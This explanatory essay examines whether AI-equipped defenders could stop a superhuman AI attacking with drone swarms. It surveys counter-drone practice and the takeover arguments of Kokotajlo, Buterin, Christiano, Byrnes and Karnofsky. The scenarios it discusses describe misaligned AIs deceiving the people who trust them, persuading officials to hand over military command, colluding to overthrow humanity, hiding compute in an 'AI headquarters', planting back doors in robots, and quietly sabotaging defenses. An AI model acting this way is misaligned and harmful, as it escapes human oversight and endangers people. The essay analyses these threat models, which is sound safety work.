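# Whether defenders equipped with their own AI could hold off a superhuman AI attacking with drones

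## How a mass drone attack is stopped, and what a superhuman attacker would change

Small drones are cheap enough for an attacker to send dozens or hundreds at once, and people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) turning on humanity often arm it with huge numbers of them. The defenders could have AI too, anything from the aiming software in a gun to a general system that does research. Many of these accounts instead have them rely on human reflexes and engineers against a hostile AI that plans, designs weapons and coordinates its machines better and faster than any human organization. Whether AI would save the defenders depends a lot on how drone defense works, and on which parts of it are slow because people do them.

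Probably the best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, an American and a Chinese superintelligence each persuade their own side that the other is building terrifying weapons, and the generals take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort. AI-managed factories produce a million robots a month. By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. The two AIs then arrange a sham peace deal in which a single successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both and inherits their distorted goals. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

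So the drones come last in this story and never have to fight their way into a defended city. The human armies are full of AI, and the arsenal includes bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. But the humans have no aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has objected that individuals need locally run AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered, in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending humanity never works out how to align AI.

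The scenario also puts one company far ahead of its American competitors. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later version by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, two rivals trail the leader by only a month. If the leader's AI turned hostile and a rival's stayed loyal, the defenders' capability lag, the time by which their best AI trails the attacker's, would be that month.

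### The steps of stopping a drone

To bring down a drone, defenders have to detect it, track it, identify it, decide what to do, engage it, and check the result, usually all within minutes. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a similar sequence, citing the U.S. Army's 2023 counter-drone manual, *ATP 3-01.81*.

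Detection is often the hardest part. Radar locates objects accurately at long range by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. But the usual air defense radars are suited to fast, high-flying jets and detect small, low, slow objects only at short range. A radar's transmissions also reveal its location. Cameras, microphones and radio receivers avoid this because they don't transmit, though they tend to be less precise. Ukraine has microphones on cell phone towers to detect the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, and most soldiers on both sides of the front carry small receivers that pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Software processes the signals, for instance by comparing a sound or radio signal with a library of known drones, while people watch the screens and decide which alarms to take seriously.

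To shoot at an object, defenders first have to turn individual detections into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and identity. They usually build it from several sensors. A microphone might notice something, for example, and a camera with a laser rangefinder then pins down where it is. Combining these reports is called sensor fusion, and software already does a fair amount of it. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, when American ships and aircraft fought off Houthi drones over the Red Sea, the AI-enabled Maven Smart System merged data from ship and aircraft radars into one picture. But the picture was delayed, and operators still spent much of their attention separating real tracks from false ones.

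Ground troops are worse off. In *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, Casey (2025), an armor officer in the Kansas Army National Guard, complains that to warn other vehicles about a drone, a crewman must fill in a report on the battlefield computer, field by field, with a separate report for each target. The report is minutes old by the time anyone receives it.

Defenders also have to establish that the object is hostile. This can be hard in Ukraine, where both sides fly the same commercial models. Some advanced systems use computer vision to compare data from several sensors and suggest an identity, but Pettyjohn and Campbell found in September 2025 that American forces generally still identified and engaged drones manually.

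Defenders must then decide whether to fire and with which weapon. The 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization, gives AI the work of sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies but leaves the choice of what to engage to people, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026). Slow reactions can delay this decision, but so can the need to identify the drones and get approval to act. In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could determine what was flying, who was flying it, and why. Better aiming software would not have helped there. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, the task force's director, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that authorities and approvals are a greater challenge than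 the technology.

Defenders can engage the drone by jamming its radio link, shooting it with a gun, burning it with a laser, or launching an interceptor, which is a missile or another drone sent to destroy it. The sensors and calculations used to aim a weapon and time its fire are called fire control. On the remote-controlled machine guns that Casey describes, a laser rangefinder helps the system calculate where to aim, while a crew member steers the gun with a joystick and fires. Some newer weapons automate more of this process. The task force has tested the Bumblebee, a small interceptor drone with automatic target recognition and software that assists with the final attack.

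The choice of weapon also affects cost. Pettyjohn and Campbell put a guided rocket at under $20,000 and a short-range air defense missile at $450,000 to $1 million, which is a very high price for stopping a cheap drone. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to counter a given amount of spending by an attacker.

Finally, the troops check whether the drone is down, and shoot again if it isn't. In the future battle that opens Casey's article, the guns do this automatically by detecting explosions and debris.

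These defenses work tolerably well against one drone or a handful. They are saturated when more targets arrive at once than they can engage in the time available. As a rough example, suppose a gun can hit drones out to one kilometer and the drones fly at 50 miles per hour, so each crosses that distance in about 45 seconds. A crew that needs ten seconds per drone will stop four, and the fifth will get through. If software cuts the ten seconds to two, the same gun stops 22. Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a planning exercise about a war over Taiwan in which one scripted attack involved a swarm of roughly 220 small drones. Ten of the faster guns could just about stop that swarm if they never missed and no two picked the same target.

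That is a big improvement from software alone, but it assumes plenty of ammunition. A defense that takes drones one by one can fail by re-aiming too slowly or running out of ammunition, and AI mostly helps with re-aiming. High-power microwaves, which disable the electronics of many small drones in one pulse, are the main way around both problems. Their range is only a few kilometers, so Pettyjohn and Campbell treat them as the last layer of a defense and still expect some drones to get through. They therefore also recommend bunkers, nets, decoys and spreading things out.

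### How much of this people must do themselves

People and machines can divide the work in three broad ways, usually labeled by the person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine may find and track the target, but a person approves each shot. With a human on the loop, the machine picks targets and fires by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon is fully autonomous. Once someone has switched it on, it selects and attacks targets with nobody positioned to intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international discussions have produced no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the American military bases its own categories mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

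Casey wants a human on the loop for drone defense, arguing that even highly proficient crews would struggle to detect, identify and engage dozens of independently moving drones. His own story suggests that the human may have little time to supervise. A sergeant has a button that overrides the gun, but at first he isn't sure what to do. He briefly wonders whether the drones on the screen are friendly, then sees from the map that they are in the wrong position for that. The system classifies them as a threat by itself and opens fire almost immediately. The sergeant agrees with the classification, but if he hadn't, he would have had only moments to override the gun, so in a fight that fast the real human decision is the earlier one to turn the system on.

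American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators keep citing such a requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. One Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the relevant directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 would define it by requiring that operators can supervise a system, intervene, and shut it down, which is compatible with a human on the loop. A presidential memorandum that same month ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that,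 according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

### Four gaps between attacker and defender

The AI in these weapons is built for one task, such as recognizing a drone, and has no general ability to plan or do research. General-purpose AI systems have improved greatly since 2024. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It also said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could reliably do some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No public system is yet superhuman at everything, as the attacker in these scenarios is. But a defender's AI in such a war would be at least as good as today's best models, and the attacker's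 would be better still.

The attacker's advantage consists of gaps in reaction speed, perception and deception, weapon design, and overall strategy. AI 2027 lists superhuman strategy, hacking and weapons development among the abilities of its AIs. Hacking is not a separate gap here because it can contribute to any of the four, for example by planting false tracks in the defenders' network.

An attacker's reaction speed matters most when defenders identify, decide and engage, the steps where people are slowest. Ordinary software already gives an attacker some of this advantage, and a superhuman attacker would also coordinate its drones much better. The task force's handbook distinguishes "mass" swarms, whose drones launch together or in sequence toward a common objective, from "intelligent" swarms, whose drones reposition and divide up tasks without constant human direction. An intelligent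 swarm may be able to exploit a gap in the defense that opens for only a few seconds.

Perception and deception cover what each side can see and what it can make the other believe. Casey notes that units send their own drones out and back through fixed points in their perimeter, so an enemy who spots the routine can fly attack drones in through the same points. A superhuman attacker could look for all such habits at once, where a human observer might find one. It could also do without some of the signals that defenders rely on today. Ross told CTC Sentinel that his task force likes to remove "the archer instead of the arrow," and described a team finding a drone's ground control station and apprehending the person there. An autonomous drone has no pilot to arrest and no control link to jam. Ross's fallback is to exploit the physics of flight. Every drone has mass, so sensors can observe it,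 and it needs rotors to stay up and a camera or other sensor to find its target. An attacker can make those things smaller and harder to notice, but it can't eliminate a drone's mass.

The weapon design gap concerns the design loop, the cycle of designing, testing, building and fielding a weapon or countermeasure. In Ukraine, jamming led both armies to steer some drones through fiber-optic cables, which can't be jammed. People often say the cycle there takes 72 hours to seven days. Ross cautions that this describes changes in frequencies and tactics, and that nobody is rolling out new hardware every week. A superhuman attacker would presumably devise both new tactics and new hardware faster, but the speedup would be smaller for hardware, which also has to be manufactured. One good design could still make a lot of defensive spending useless. Pettyjohn and Campbell already expect China to harden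 some of its drones against microwaves, the best available defense against a large swarm.

Strategy is the choice of where, when and whether to fight, and an advantage in it can make the other three gaps irrelevant. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched drones from hidden compartments in trucks that it had smuggled into Russia. According to the task force's handbook, they destroyed roughly a third of Russia's strategic bombers. The drones didn't have to evade Russia's border defenses, because the trucks had already carried them past. Humans planned that operation. The AIs in the race ending go further and persuade people to give them command of both arsenals, so they have no air defense left to beat. An excellent AI gunner would narrow the gap in reaction speed but not the gap in strategy.

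### What counts as closing the gap

The most demanding meaning is equal ability, where the defenders' AI matches the attacker's in all four respects. The defenders may not need that much, but even equal ability might not save them, because their costs could still be much higher than the attacker's. If they need a $450,000 missile to stop each cheap drone, they would run out of money first.

A lower standard for the defenders is survival. Pettyjohn and Campbell set a similar standard for American forces, which they want to be able to defeat or absorb drone attacks while carrying on with their other missions. For a whole society, it would mean keeping food, power and government going despite serious damage. A weaker AI might manage that with enough guns, shelters and spare parts, even if the attacker consistently outthinks it.

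At a minimum, a defense must delay the attacker long enough for other measures to work, such as cutting power to the data centers that run it or retaking the factories that build its drones. A defense that is certain to collapse in a month could be enough if the other measures need a week. But delay helps whichever side uses it better. In AI 2027, a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, and Consensus-1 waits to strike because it grows stronger in the meantime. Defenders who held such an attacker off for a year, and did nothing else with the time, would face about twice as many factories.

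## The case that defenders with their own AI would keep up

People who expect AI-equipped defenders to keep up argue that a world advanced enough to produce a superintelligent attacker would also have far better defenses than today's guns and jammers, which they rarely claim would be enough. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accuses Kokotajlo and his co-authors of forgetting this. In their scenario, the leading AI quickly gains godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defenses stay roughly where they were. Yet medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even aging by 2029, and it would be strange if none of that progress reached the defenders.

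### The second-strongest AI

Buterin's main argument is that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters in buildings by then. Fitting out buildings is a much smaller job than rebuilding the landscape, so an AI well behind the strongest could still finish on time. But that AI would have to be working for humans, and Kokotajlo doubts that any of the leading AIs would be.

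Buterin's best example is disease, because he gives numbers for it. He guesses that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by a further factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5, for an 18-fold cut overall. A measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number down to one at most, and the outbreak would stop growing. An engineered germ could be worse than measles, but the calculation shows how several partial defenses can combine into a good one.

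He concedes that a hacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find lots of bugs. But he argues that once such tools are public, developers can run them before releasing their software, leaving little for hackers to find. He admits that most cybersecurity experts are less optimistic. He wants people to have loyal personal AIs to defend them against superhuman persuasion, and he imagines these AIs as only "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent" than the persuader.

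Kokotajlo accepts much of this. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he agrees that a rival, aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared the right countermeasures. He also says he could imagine a messy war instead of the clean massacre in his scenario. But he fears the attacker would think of a plan the defenders had missed, and that a six-month lead would be too large for them to overcome.

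### From air filters to interceptors

Buterin writes only a couple of sentences about drones. He grants that his biological defenses wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones, but says such drones couldn't deliver a sudden, clean victory. He also says it is "intuitively much more clear" how to defend against them symmetrically, though he doesn't explain how.

The construction argument applies fairly well to drones, since an AI that could refit the world's buildings could presumably also make a great many radars, guns and interceptors. The arithmetic of disease doesn't apply, because drones don't multiply by hitting people. An epidemic dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so a defense can let some infections through and still end it. But if defenders cut an attack of a million drones by a factor of 18, about 56,000 would still arrive.

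The attacker can also choose where its drones arrive. Suppose the attacker builds 10,000 drones, and the defenders build 10,000 interceptors and divide them evenly among 100 cities. The attacker can then send all 10,000 drones at one city, which has only 100 interceptors. Defenders with enough warning could move interceptors around, and cheap interceptors would help, but matching the attacker's production is not enough by itself. Air filters don't have this problem, because they work about as well in one building as in another.

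The attacker's industry is what multiplies in a drone war. Defenders who destroyed drone factories faster than robots could rebuild them would end the threat, much as quarantine ends an epidemic. That requires going on the attack, and Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves." One of his reasons is that a powerful AI could take over a top-down defense and turn it into a weapon, which is a serious worry about any national network of automatic guns. Kokotajlo replied that the right approach depends on the case. Societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because it isn't feasible to armor everyone. Drones seem more like murder than like disease in this respect, since bunkers and nets help but people still have to go outside to farm and repair power lines.

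The argument is stronger if defenders only need to deter an attack. Buterin suggests that a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position. A drone war carries that risk, since it would be obvious from the start and the survivors might retaliate. But a deterred attacker can wait and grow stronger, as Consensus-1 does.

Buterin also sets three conditions for his defenses to work. Local authorities that the attacker doesn't control must run physical security, including anti-drone defenses. The attacker must be unable to hack all of those defenses at once. And the attacker must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on whether governments all buy from one big supplier or develop their own systems. The generals in the race ending of AI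 2027 don't meet it at all.

### Accelerating defense

These ideas belong to a program Buterin has promoted since *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he writes that this should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge."

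Drones fit the program awkwardly because the same drone can defend one country and attack another, which makes them riskier to accelerate than air filters. Buterin pointed out in 2024, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own. Ukraine was the defender, but an invader could use the same weapons to sink ships. Buterin warned in the same interview that military technology easily has unintended consequences.

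Vitalik Buterin found one criticism of d/acc most compelling, that there may be no time for it. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, defenders can't spend half a century improving their buildings. He would therefore slow down the attacker's side as well. If making people legally liable for the damage their AI does proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

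He also worries that the second-strongest AI could be far behind the strongest. If all AIs grow exponentially, he told 80,000 Hours, the ratio between them stays the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, the leader pulls away. Suppose, for example, that each AI's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, and the leader starts 10% ahead. By the time the follower has become ten times as capable as it was, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. A discovery that only the leader makes could widen the gap even more suddenly. The construction argument is much weaker if the defenders' AI is that far behind.

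Buterin still thinks relying on one leader would be worse. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he opposes "Plan C," under which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He wants more groups to have their own defensive capacity.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He expected humanity to have the best AI, rather than the second-best that Buterin is prepared to rely on. LeCun argued that sharing AI openly would speed up progress so much that "the bad guys always trail behind." If an AI behaved badly, by accident or by design, he said "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, just as police and armies deal with people who behave badly.

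The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans already own very powerful weapons, and that he considers this a bigger danger than AI. This is a weak answer. He gave a better one elsewhere in the interview, saying that AIs will have the goals people give them and that none will take over the world a minute after someone switches it on. If he is right, there is no superhuman attacker to fight. But his argument is little help in working out what would happen if a hostile AI were already ahead.

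The comparison with the police is still useful. Police usually win because they can send more officers and most people are on their side, not because each officer is smarter than each criminal.

### Stealing the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a more careful argument about what a majority can do. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, builds on earlier work by Jessica Taylor. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The argument then runs as follows:

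1. Divide the humans into 99 groups with 1% each. Counting the AI, there are now 100 players of equal size.
2. Assume that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. This is the strategy-stealing assumption.
3. The players then have equal resources and equally good options, so by symmetry each should end up with about 1% of the influence.
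4. The 99 human groups together should therefore keep about 99%.

The influence in step 2 has to be flexible, meaning that humans can decide later what to do with it. Money, computers and factories all qualify. "Stealing" a strategy here means using one that is equally good. The assumption is only that such a strategy exists, and the defenders' own AI would have to find it without waiting to see what the attacking AI does. A defender who copied an attack move by move would always be one move behind, which is especially dangerous in a surprise attack.

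For drones, this means that if the AI can build a hidden drone factory with its 1%, each human group can build one too, and humanity would have 99 factories to the AI's one. Humans can also attack the AI's factories and data centers if drones turn out to favor the attacker. Christiano adds that a large majority often doesn't need to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out.

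Taylor's symmetry argument concerns "unit-sum" games, in which the players' shares always add up to the same total, but war shrinks the total. If 1% of the world's resources is enough to wreck the rest, humans could end up with 99% of a ruined world.

Christiano calls the assumption "a good enough approximation" that people can basically act as if it were true and then look for ways it might fail, though he doesn't think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it might fail, several of which involve values and persuasion. Four seem to matter most in a physical war.

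He considers alignment the most important. If people can build smart AIs but can't make them loyal, the defenders would have 99% of the factories but no smart AI they could trust to run them. Building a very smart AI would then be a good strategy only for someone who happens to share its goals.

Humans are also physically fragile. An AI can threaten people with a plague or wreck the ecosystems that feed them, and humans can't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so the advantage could go the other way. An explosive drone can cut the power to a data center as well as kill a person. But an AI, unlike a person, can keep copies of itself in many data centers. Christiano also considers storing humans to revive them later, which he thinks is workable but would make most people very unhappy.

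An attacker that doesn't care whether the world survives has an advantage, because it can take risks that cautious defenders won't. Christiano isn't very worried about this, since it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, but in a drone war against humanity the attacker is trying to cause it. He is less sure about a related problem, in which a group with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. Those with the other 99% can't copy that threat, because they want the world to survive.

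Finally, the 99 groups have to coordinate. Christiano suggests that AIs may have goals that are easier to state exactly, and so easier to combine into a shared plan. He expects humans to coordinate well enough, but failing to do so in a war could be disastrous. An AI with 1% of the resources would lose to all 99 groups fighting together. If it could fight them one at a time, while the others hesitated or kept their interceptors at home, each fight would be even at first, and plundering the groups it beat would make later fights easier.

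Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in the discussion under Christiano's post that humans may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. He added that an AI that defers to its users even when they are wrong would do worse than one that answers to nobody. Christiano replied that he had in mind AIs with broad instructions, such as acquiring resources while keeping the user in control of them. Broad instructions help, but a general still faces a difficult decision if the AI recommends stripping the air defenses from a large city for reasons that no one on the staff can follow.

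He still thinks things could go badly. In November 2026, he warned on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*.

### Six centuries of war deaths

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argues that if new technology regularly gave attackers a huge advantage, we should see it in the historical record. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

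Tabarrok finds the same stability in computing and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware haven't grown to endanger a large share of the internet economy. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes it harder for attackers to defend what they have. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

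The graph is less reassuring than it seems, because its scale is logarithmic and a line that looks fairly level includes swings from about 1 death per 100,000 people a year to about 100. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, also objects that deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders a great advantage in the First World War, yet it was one of the deadliest wars in the record. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, which has become so concentrated that many attackers must have won. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%.

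The evidence from computing is also doubtful, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. The losses would therefore look tolerable whichever side technology favored. In encryption, the balance clearly did shift toward defenders. Governments in the Second World War could break each other's codes with teams of brilliant people, but today anyone can download encryption that no government is known to be able to break. This shift counts against Tabarrok's claim of stability, though it is a hopeful sign for defenders.

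O'Keefe's most important objection is that an attacker's advantage only has to last long enough to win. Stronger neighbors have conquered or wiped out many societies throughout history, and the later loss of that advantage did not help the victims. He also argued that the worst wars have been getting deadlier, but moved significantly away from that view after a critic presented a statistical analysis of war deaths.

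The attackers in Tabarrok's data were people who meant to live in the world afterward. Physicists have long known how to design nuclear bombs that would spread lasting radioactivity over huge areas, but leaders who want to go on living on Earth have little use for them. Most wars also stop well short of extermination because one side surrenders, but surrender helps the losers only if the winner wants something from them. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. Humans would need sealed shelters to survive, while an AI that no longer depended on human labor would hardly have to defend itself.

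Tabarrok's argument is stronger for explosive drones than for poisoned air. Explosive drones can destroy servers, robots and power lines as well as people, so an AI that invents a good one risks defenders copying it and using it against the AI's own hardware. The insect-sized drones in AI 2027 use poison, which doesn't harm robots, so defenders who copied them would have no target.

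## The case that the attacker would stay ahead

The pessimists mostly accept that a world with superintelligence could have far better defenses than today's. But they doubt that people would build those defenses in time and let a friendly AI use them, and they expect the attacker to pick a weapon the defenses don't cover.

### What a friendly AI may not do

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued for years that good AIs may not be able to stop bad ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. He argues that destruction is easier than protection, that people wouldn't trust a friendly AI enough to let it take drastic steps, and that its resources would be limited. Someone would also have to stop people from creating more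 hostile AIs, which he argues is hard to do without drastic steps.

He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The other options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AIs that don't accept human correction fight hostile ones, or setting up a massive defense after an AI catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these.

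Two of his premises, about destruction and resources, apply directly to physical war. Drones illustrate the first, since a cheap one can wreck a power transformer that takes a year or more to replace. But the defenders can do the same to the attacker's factories. The premise favors the attacker mainly if the attacker can hide, because the locations of the defenders' cities are already known.

The premise about trust matters in war because it slows the defenders down. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes distinguishes "helper" AIs, which do what their human supervisors want, from autonomous AIs, which do what they think best. He is "pretty strongly pessimistic" that humans with helper AIs could defend themselves against a ruthless autonomous one, though he adds that reasonable people can disagree. Good autonomous AIs would be better able to compete with it, because they could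 invent technology and copy and improve themselves without human involvement. He has mixed feelings about building them, because everything would then depend on whether they had good values.

Byrnes also warns against imagining the defenders' AI in two incompatible ways. People picture humans supervising it very closely when they consider whether it is safe, but picture it working at full machine speed when they consider whether it can compete. Suppose the AI can redesign an interceptor in an hour, but a review board needs a week to check the design. Making the AI ten times faster would save only 54 minutes. An attacker with no review board would avoid the week's wait, although it would still have to manufacture its design.

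The defenders could abolish the board, which would remove the delay but leave them relying completely on the AI's loyalty. Byrnes expects pressure to do so, because people who let their AIs make fast decisions for reasons they don't understand would outcompete everyone else.

Laws also restrict the defenders more than the attacker, according to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post that cites Byrnes. People own the defensive AI and are liable for what it does, so it can't break into a stranger's server to look for a hostile AI. The hostile AI can ignore the law, so it can hack other people's systems and hire people with stolen money. But the law also helps the defenders by giving them legitimate access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

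I would expect the legal disadvantage to matter most before the fighting starts.

A government at war can bomb a data center, but in peacetime its AI would generally need the owner's consent or evidence of a crime to act against one, and the data center might be in another country. An attacker that broke no laws until the day it struck would be very hard to stop legally.

Defenders could still win, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), he expects the future to contain both closely supervised AIs and out-of-control ones, because somebody trying to win a war, get rich or just see what happens will build an AI with strong goals of its own. He thinks the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance, regulation and much else, and he leans pessimistic. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), he replies to LeCun that good AIs can't stop bad ones if nobody knows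 how to make a powerful AI good.

### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the attacker wouldn't even need to be superhuman. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. His calculation uses a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for estimating how much computing power such an AI would need:

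1. Training the AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing power that trained it could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for one year.

That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently.

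The answer depends heavily on the first two numbers. If training took only 10^27 operations and the compute needed to run each copy stayed the same, the calculation would give about 300,000 copies. That is still a huge research organization, but it is no longer comparable to the human population.

The copies would also need a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second and uses about 700 watts. Running 300 million copies at once would take 30 million of these chips and 21 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more efficient, but that many copies would be hard to hide in one place, and defenders who found them could cut their power.

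Karnofsky anticipates the objection that people could switch the servers off. He expects the AIs to behave themselves until they have what he calls an "AI headquarters," a property where they can safely run servers and build military equipment. They might use bribes, threats or promises to get people to rent the servers and buy the land. On paper the headquarters would belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice it. Or the AIs could stay on a company's own servers and pretend to do their jobs.

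Once established, the headquarters could grow, split into several sites, and acquire enough weapons that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries. The AIs there could also help people manufacture robots with hidden back doors. These back doors may be the most important part of the plan for a drone war, because three hundred million AIs without bodies can't assemble drones themselves but could take over the robots that do.

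Karnofsky's argument depends as much on the AIs' coordination as on their numbers. He assumes that they all work together against humanity, which is why he thinks a balance of power between companies and governments wouldn't help. If half the copies were loyal, his figures would be a reason for optimism, because the defenders would have 150 million tireless workers of their own as well as nearly all the world's existing factories and soldiers.

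In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeovers, asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to the humans in exchange for a reward. Humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, whereas an AI plotting a coup is a proven liar that needs its partners' trust. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that humans couldn't enforce or verify a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful.

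Finnveden favored offering deals anyway, but thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that some AIs might settle for much less. An informer who revealed the location of a hidden drone factory could help the defenders more than thousands of interceptors would, provided they could tell an honest informer from one trying to misdirect their strikes.

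### Building defenses before the attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, objects to the idea that defensive AI will stay ahead if progress is gradual. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 hadn't led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defenses.

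These examples show that a defense can be technically possible and still not exist when people need it. They don't show that this always happens. Nobody had the job of building an AI to treat chatbot psychosis, but armies are responsible for preparing for attacks and prepare for some of them years in advance. Yudkowsky was also making a general point, without having read Buterin's essay.

Drones have already done harm in Ukraine and elsewhere, so defenders have had a warning, and governments are spending money on drone defense. Yet American forces were still engaging drones mostly by hand more than three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger for a weapon that nobody has used yet, because defenders would have to build the countermeasure before seeing an attack, and the first attack might be decisive.

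### The better player with the better cards

In his comments replying to Buterin, Kokotajlo concedes that there could be a messy war, because history is usually chaotic and he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep AI 2027 short and simple. But he thinks that if the first superintelligence is deceptive, and both its developer and the American government trust it, it would be the superior player and also have "the better hand of cards."

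This concession makes drone defenses such as interceptors and bunkers more important than in the original scenario, because the drones would have to fight organized armies instead of hunting survivors.

Kokotajlo agrees that defenses meeting Buterin's three conditions could prevent an instant, total victory. But to avoid losing the war, a country such as France would have to beat the robots and drones that the attacker had produced in both the United States and China. Those two economies are together roughly fifteen times the size of France's even before AI starts expanding them, so a French AI as capable as the attacker's would still command a much smaller army.

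Finnveden suggested dividing the American military between AIs from different companies, so that no single AI could command all of it. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible but predicted that it wouldn't happen. He argued that dividing the military would slow the country down in its race with China, that the government would by then trust the leading company's AI, and that this AI would be superhuman at politics and persuasion. The AI could also quietly neglect any defensive projects that threatened its plans.

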